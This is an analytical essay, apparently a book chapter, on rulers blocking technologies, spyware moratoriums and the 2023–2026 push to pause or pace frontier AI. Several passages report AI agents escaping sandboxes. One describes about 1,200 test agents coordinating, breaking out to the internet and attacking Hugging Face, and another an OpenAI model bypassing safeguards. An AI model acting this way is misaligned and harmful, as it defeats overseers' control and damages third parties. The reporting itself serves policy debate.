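Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples of blocking are the Russian and Austrian empires of the early nineteenth century. Both had absolute monarchs, nobles who lived off unfree peasants, and a fear of revolution. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Historians cited by Acemoglu and Robinson say that Nicholas I of Russia, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, deliberately held back industry and allowed only one railway line.

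Defeat in the Crimean War led the next tsar, Alexander II, to free the serfs and begin building railways on a large scale. The old fears about railways proved well founded in October 1905, when striking railway workers brought the empire to a halt and Nicholas II had to promise an elected parliament.

The history fits the model only partly. Nicholas I was more favourable to railways than many of his ministers. His finance minister, Egor Kankrin, thought they would waste money and encourage pointless travel, but in 1842 the tsar overruled such objections and ordered a state railway from St Petersburg to Moscow. A line from Warsaw towards Vienna opened in the same decade, and in 1849 Russia used it to send troops against the revolution in Hungary. By 1855 Russia still had only about 1,000 kilometres of track, less than a tenth as much as Britain. Shortages of money and engineers explain some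 of that gap, so it can't all be attributed to a ruler blocking change.

Austria also accepted railways earlier than the model implies. Francis died in 1835, and his successor licensed a steam railway the following year. The government began building its own lines in the early 1840s, under the same conservative ministers and several years before the revolution of 1848.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history "speculative" and say it needs proper statistical testing. The largest difficulty is that nobody measured how secure these rulers were. Nicholas I crushed a revolt in his first weeks and then reigned for thirty years, so one could call him firmly entrenched, and the model would then predict that he welcomed industry. The Crimean defeat could have changed policy by making the tsar less secure at home or by making foreign armies more frightening. As long as historians judge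 rulers' security partly by their behaviour, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

#### Did the Ottoman sultans ban printing?

The Ottoman Empire used to be the standard example of a ruler blocking an invention. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in the 1480s on pain of death, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Muslims in the empire had no press until 1727. Acemoglu and Robinson told a version of it in *Why Nations Fail* (2012).

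The evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing is poor. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) calls the ban a rumour and traces it to writers in early modern Europe. Ottoman authors adopted the story in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it an accepted fact. Jews were printing in Istanbul by about 1493, and Armenians and Greeks later had presses there, so the rulers did not keep the machine itself out.

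When Sultan Ahmed III licensed a press for the court official İbrahim Müteferrika in 1727, his decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, by Ayalon's count in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, including that books would become numerous. But Müteferrika published only 17 titles before his press closed in the 1740s, and printing in Turkish and Arabic took hold only in the following century. Few people could read, and an established trade of copyists already supplied those who could. Weak demand explains the delay at least as well as a sultan's fear of printing does.

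The rulers still restricted printing, however. The licence of 1727 excluded religious works, which made up much of what people read and were where printing might have caused the most trouble. Nicholas I did something similar when he built a railway that the state owned and the army could use. In the model, a ruler can only allow or block a technology. This leaves out allowing it under conditions the ruler sets, which is often the most attractive option.

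Better-documented bans on communication suggest that blocking alone gives rulers limited protection. In 1983 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government made Romanians register their typewriters with the police, so that officers could trace anonymous leaflets. In 1989 Romanians heard about the first protests largely from foreign radio stations, and crowds overthrew him within about ten days. The restriction probably did make it harder to organise opposition before then, as there was very little of it. China's leaders instead let the internet grow and then filtered and monitored it, which has given them the economic benefit and more information about their critics than typewriter records could have provided.

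### A moratorium on selling spyware

Outsiders may try to keep a technology away from authoritarian governments by stopping the companies that sell it. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, secretly takes control of a phone and copies its messages, location and calls. In July 2021 journalists and Amnesty International revealed that government customers had used it against journalists, activists and politicians in many countries. NSO denied wrongdoing.

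In August 2021 eight independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council asked every state to halt the sale and transfer of spyware until rules guaranteed that buyers would respect human rights. According to UN News' *Spyware*, they said a UN expert had asked for the same thing in 2019 and governments had ignored it. The experts work in a personal capacity, so their request was not binding. A week later the International Commission of Jurists and 155 other organisations asked states to halt the use of spyware as well as its sale and transfer, in *States must implement an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (2021).

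In April 2022, Costa Rica became the first government to support a spyware moratorium, according to Access Now's *Stop Pegasus*. Costa Rica is not a significant seller of spyware, and no major exporter has adopted the moratorium.

#### What governments did instead

In November 2021 the United States put NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on its export blacklist, which meant that officials would by default refuse licences to supply them (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). The credit agency Moody's soon warned that NSO might default on its debts. The Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported the same month that Israel had cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37, removing Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco, among others. For authoritarian buyers, this was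 probably closer to a moratorium than anything the UN experts obtained.

Britain and France chose to regulate the trade in commercial hacking tools. In 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and campaigners. The talks produced a voluntary code for states in 2025 and guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026. Under the guidelines, sellers should vet their customers and stop supporting any that are likely to commit serious abuses, but there are no penalties for sellers that don't comply. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reported that 14 of the 43 governments at the meeting, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines. Campaigners had asked for stronger measures, including a compulsory switch for disabling the software remotely, according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines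 for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*.

Critics say the Pall Mall Process has replaced the idea of a halt with that of responsible use. In *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, says it moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. Its defenders reply that a small group of states can at least make progress on a narrow problem. Israel and India, which both have important spyware industries, have stayed out. NSO used a January 2026 report to advertise its participation in the process, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

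#### Where the trade went

The spyware market has grown since the call for a moratorium. According to Lawfare, British intelligence estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade. The figure for commercial hacking tools in general is now about 100. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes an Atlantic Council study that found more than 500 companies and other entities in over 40 countries taking part in the trade.

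Resellers help spyware sellers avoid controls. The study found that the Israeli company Quadream used one to promote its spyware outside Israel and get round European export rules. Bangladesh used a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands to buy from a supplier linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* reports that new suppliers are appearing in India, partly because European rules have tightened. Similar displacement followed uneven rules in biology, but here the buyers are governments and can protect their suppliers.

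American policy has also become less consistent. The Biden administration signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon for the immigration agency in 2024 and then suspended it. An American investment firm bought Paragon late that year, and the Trump administration lifted the suspension in 2025. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that an American company also acquired the Israeli firm Candiru in 2025, while Candiru was still on the blacklist. A government that buys spyware has less reason to want the trade ended and is less credible when it asks others to stop.

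A moratorium that took effect would weaken some authoritarian governments more than others. China and Russia can develop their own surveillance tools, so a halt to commercial sales would hardly affect them. Smaller autocracies would lose tools they could not easily build themselves, although they could still watch their opponents by using informers, seizing phones or ordering telephone companies to hand over records. They might also come to depend on China if it offered to supply them.

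Elected governments would lose the same tools, and some of them have misused spyware too. Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that prosecutors charged nine people on 3 December 2026 in Poland's investigation of Pegasus surveillance. Poland had bought the software under a previous government, which lost power in the 2023 election. In most of the autocracies that bought it, the officials responsible still control the prosecutors.

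## How did slowing AI become a political demand, and who uses it?

Companies that sell spyware had nothing to gain from a halt to spyware sales, so only outsiders asked for one. Outsiders were also the first to ask for a pause in AI development, in 2023, and the companies ignored them. By the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed some of their own work and were asking for limits that would bind their rivals too. The first supporters of a pause wanted developers to stop, while the companies' leaders want everyone to slow down, which they call pacing.

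### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers. If the developers did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

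No laboratory stopped. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, and that his company was not yet training GPT-4's successor. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month. Researchers who study the harms of existing AI, such as Timnit Gebru, complained that the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and so helped to advertise them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought its demands were far too modest. Critics repeated both complaints in 2026.

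The letter did better at getting attention. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though it committed them to nothing. The White House obtained voluntary safety promises from the companies that July, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

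In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all kinds of work. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported it. This was closer to a moratorium than a prohibition, because it could end. However, the signatories named nobody to judge whether either condition had been met, so opponents of superintelligence could argue indefinitely that it had not.

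The heads of the leading companies did not sign. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, saw no sign that companies would pause by themselves. He wanted Britain to organise an international agreement, as it had helped to do for chemical weapons and landmines.

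### An option to stop later

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that developers establish a way to slow down or pause together if AI began to improve itself faster than society could cope with. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, until perhaps they need no human help. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026).

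Some headlines described this as a call to pause, including Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026). Anthropic had asked only for the option to pause. It said a useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to agree, with rules about what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. One laboratory stopping alone would mostly change which company was in front. Anthropic had already applied that reasoning to itself in February, when it withdrew a promise to hold back potentially dangerous AI even when rivals were close to matching it.

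In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The number of signatories later grew to 1,386. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left. Sutskever commented that the idea would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

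The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), thought this was why so many people signed. Employees could support preparing a way to slow AI development without deciding when to use it or accepting a particular view of how AI might cause a catastrophe. The word "pacing" also had fewer negative associations than "pause". The letter's caution made it easy for companies to support too. According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026), OpenAI responded that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

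### Amodei's three steps

In early September, OpenAI's leaders moved further toward supporting a slowdown. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described the company's appeals on 9 September. Two days later, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories.

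Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. Companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, he argued, but should not stop training them. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and they report incidents, much as bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
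2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They need their governments' help because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. In the meantime, the United States keeps its controls on exports to China.

According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The first step has progressed the most. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, though Mowshowitz finds that neither gives them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. On the third step, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and an incident notification system after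 their presidents met in September.

Endorsing the second step required no sacrifice from the companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models that autumn.

### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei and Altman published new essays within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. It would delay again if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects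 continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it could detect misuse better. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. It can still use the new model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

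The waiting period is one of five principles he proposed for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. They would also have to submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

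OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI suggests setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how far a system may exceed human ability.

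OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. It said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This was a pause in the sense used in the 2023 letter, but OpenAI made the decision alone, applied it to its own models and ended it when it wished.

#### How much time the measures gain

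The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put Anthropic's measures into its model of how fast AI will develop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland reports that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run starts late but with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment, not to postpone powerful AI, and the figure does not measure those improvements.

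The waiting periods have more effect in the same model. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays are limited because a company that cannot use its newest model continues with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reached a similar result for superintelligence, but it also used the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's result.

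In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On these estimates, his proposed law would gain a few months.

#### Campaigners who want a real stop

Lifland wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing its lead. He expects that learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any American lead.

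The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to 50, when he thought the driver should stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. A 14-day wait after each generation of Claude would add only twelve weeks, even if dangerous AI were still six generations away.

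Amodei objects to stopping because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and developers can build AI safely. A pause that China joined and both sides could verify would answer only the first objection, so Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want a pause if everybody took part. People who would want one disagree with the campaigners mainly about whether China can be brought in, while those who would still object disagree about the danger itself. Amodei has given few reasons for his confidence that companies can control that danger.

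### Why the companies changed their minds

Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious degree, so studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. This is a reasonable argument for a risk-management moratorium, which is useful only if people can study the danger during the pause.

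This argument is a weaker reason for ignoring the 2023 letter. The letter's signatories said they wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, and wanted governments to create capable regulators. None of this required a more advanced model, and much of it reappears in Amodei's proposals of November 2026.

Still, the evidence had changed a good deal since the 2023 letter, which warned about systems that did not yet exist. By 2026 AI was visibly speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, partly because AI was helping with the research. Amodei says this acceleration, which he dates to the summer, was one of two things that convinced him.

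The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks independently. Some of their safeguards had been reduced, but they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Perez describes how they found a way to exchange messages and broke out onto the open internet, where 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own test. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. Milder incidents at Anthropic itself made it harder to blame one careless competitor.

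Employees added pressure from inside the companies. Amodei writes that rivals adopt a safety practice once enough recruits mention it as a reason for choosing Anthropic. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so a letter signed by more than a thousand of them was hard to dismiss. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture broken. The resignations came too late to explain the June and July appeals, but they kept the subject in the news during the autumn.

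Public opinion does not fully explain why slowing AI became a political demand, because it already favoured a pause in 2023. In YouGov polls that spring, about 60 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause and about 20 per cent opposed it. In a 2025 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all. Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording, but support for caution seems to have been broad throughout and to have had little effect on the companies. Politicians paid more attention in 2026, when candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the midterm elections, usually on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots rather than on slowing research.

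The companies' commercial position had changed too. In 2023 OpenAI was clearly ahead, and a six-month pause at the level of GPT-4 would have let its competitors catch up. By late 2026 the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Each could lose its place by stopping alone, but would lose little if they all slowed down together. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI keep asking for common rules. Their fears may still be sincere, since a company that believes in the danger and fears its rivals would ask for the same thing.

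### A sales pitch?

Anthropic published its June appeal three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Channels TV reported that White House officials and competitors were already accusing the company of using safety as a pretext to slow its rivals. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the second essay followed eleven days later.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a blog post by a programmer who uses AI agents every day, makes the most detailed case that the delay was marketing. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to its revenue on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, but after the listing Amodei presented it as leadership. Outsiders never saw the original timetable and don't decide when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing, so investors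 saw new products arrive on schedule. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blogger also shows that Anthropic gave up little by delaying and that the delay was impossible to check, which is a fair criticism even if Anthropic's motives were good. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can help to sell it, but that does not explain why Lifland, Häggström and Bengio, who have no AI model to sell, want far stricter limits than Anthropic does.

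Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents keep out new competitors. He also objects that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not directly burden most small firms, but they would make it more expensive to become a large one.

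Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, and Amodei's November essay opposes overriding most of them. The draft seems more consistent with seeking mild regulation than with using strict regulation to exclude competitors.

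### Washington's answers

President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, the Associated Press reported. The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted laboratories to answer for what they built, but his priority was staying ahead of China. By early November Trump was telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that he opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

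Rejecting a "moratorium" lets these politicians treat quite different proposals, including mandatory testing, as surrender to China. Johnson answered as though someone had proposed a halt, although Amodei had explicitly ruled one out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could slow down and stay ahead of China.

The administration has been willing to stop particular models at its own discretion. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, after someone demonstrated a way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until it had fixed the problem, and full access returned on 1 July. The order was an export control, issued without a public finding. An executive order signed a week earlier had explicitly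 declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. Perez concludes that American law has no general rule about who may stop an AI system, or on what evidence. The White House has also supported embedded evaluators in the Accord on Super Intelligence.

Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, and by early December there were three larger proposals, which the news site Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

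| Proposal | What it adds |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

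Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act would let officials slow development across the industry, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time by the companies' own forecasts. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of all three bills, but Trump could veto any of them. Amodei also supports three separate bills to tighten controls on chip exports. These may well attract Republican votes more easily than a limit on the pace of development would, and they directly affect how China interprets the whole campaign.

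### China's answers

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) argues that American companies that want to slow down and politicians who refuse disagree over methods but share the goal of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that American firms were nervous because Chinese models had improved so fast. Ma said that no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

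Part of this charge is accurate. Amodei's September essay asks for stricter chip controls and for action against Chinese laboratories that copy American models by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). He says openly that he wants to keep the American lead. A Chinese reader could reasonably see this as a plan for the United States to slow down a little and make China slow down more. France objected similarly in 1921, when Britain proposed to abolish submarines and keep its battleships. But Ma's prediction was partly wrong, since OpenAI did pause some training in September and Anthropic later delayed its next model. A desire to contain China also doesn't explain why so many employees signed a letter asking for an international effort.

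The Foreign Ministry was more guarded than the newspaper. When asked about the slowdown proposals on 14 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper good governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. The newspaper and the analysts it interviewed accused the companies of trying to contain China, but Guo did not in the remarks that Qi reports.

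At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, co-hosted by Tsinghua University, senior Chinese advisers rejected US calls to slow frontier AI research (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Free Press Journal, 2026) relays the *South China Morning Post*'s report of the discussion. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

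They were less opposed to limits than this sounds. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to Amodei's about recursive self-improvement. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. The headline's "Chinese leaders" is an exaggeration, because these are advisers and institute heads who cannot commit the government. Their agreement that development comes first is still informative about official policy, since people in such positions rarely contradict it in public.

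Other Chinese statements express more concern about the danger. In February *China Daily* published *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In June Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that the risks of losing control of technology were increasingly prominent, and that serious consequences could follow if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026).

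In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay entitled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

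*Qiushi* would not have printed this if the leadership considered the fear of losing control foolish or a foreign trick. The essay is therefore a reason to doubt that the Global Times article reflects what the party believes. But the essay is theoretical, and neither *Qiushi* nor Premier Li has committed China to train smaller models, wait between generations of models or admit inspectors. A government that fears losing control of AI can still decide to develop AI faster, so that it depends less on American companies to keep it safe.

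What the Chinese government does with the incident notification system agreed in September would be better evidence of its policy. Gong urged both countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were expected to continue this work, but they do not appear to have met about it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

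## Would a slower United States lose its AI lead to China?

The Chinese advisers who spoke in Hong Kong in December put development first, and many American officials assume that Chinese companies would carry on if American ones stopped. If they are right, a pause would give an authoritarian rival time to catch up. Another concern is that a lead of a few months could soon grow into one that nobody can close, because AI already speeds up AI research. The government that held it might break into its rivals' networks, overtake them militarily and watch its own citizens more closely than any police state has. Countries that misjudged earlier arms races could usually recover, but a country that misjudged this one might not be able to.

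David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which responded to the superintelligence statement of October 2025 by pointing out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced more than $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence. The institute warned that a moratorium by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei accepts much of this argument. In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

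Whether they are right depends on how large the lead is, whether China could keep up its current pace without American models to learn from, and whether a few months' advantage is enough to dominate anyone.

### How far behind is China?

The most widely cited estimate of the American lead comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into a single score. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long ago the best American model was at the level of that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The average gap is seven months, and the shortest is four. The gap was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The newest models in the data date from December 2025, so the average doesn't reflect later releases.

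Estimates from 2026 are in the same range. Britain's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. The Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed by about three to six months, according to the think tank CFR. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best model anyone can download, which is Chinese, matched the hacking skills of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

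Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on the choice of test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the published tests, perhaps unintentionally. Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to it because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

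The gap between American and Chinese models also changes over time. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China had shown it could close the gap quickly, even if American companies pulled ahead again. American companies did pull ahead again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later reported that the best public American model scored 65 on one index and the best Chinese model 47, and that the lag might be growing to nine months. Part of the change came from new tests that the index's compilers had added.

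All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A government would need the second measure to know how long it could stop without losing its lead, but nobody can observe it in advance.

### Sixteen times the compute

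The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how far behind China would be if it had to rely on itself. According to its figures, as ChinaTalk gives them, the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

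Sixteen is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. The 6.5 months gained from distillation equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI observes. This match supports the estimate but does not strongly confirm it, because if the institute had overestimated the value of both compute and distillation, the two errors could cancel out.

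The estimate for distillation is the less certain of the two because the institute calibrated it on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one such experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, but a big model close to the frontier has less to gain from distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reaches a similar conclusion to the institute's, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

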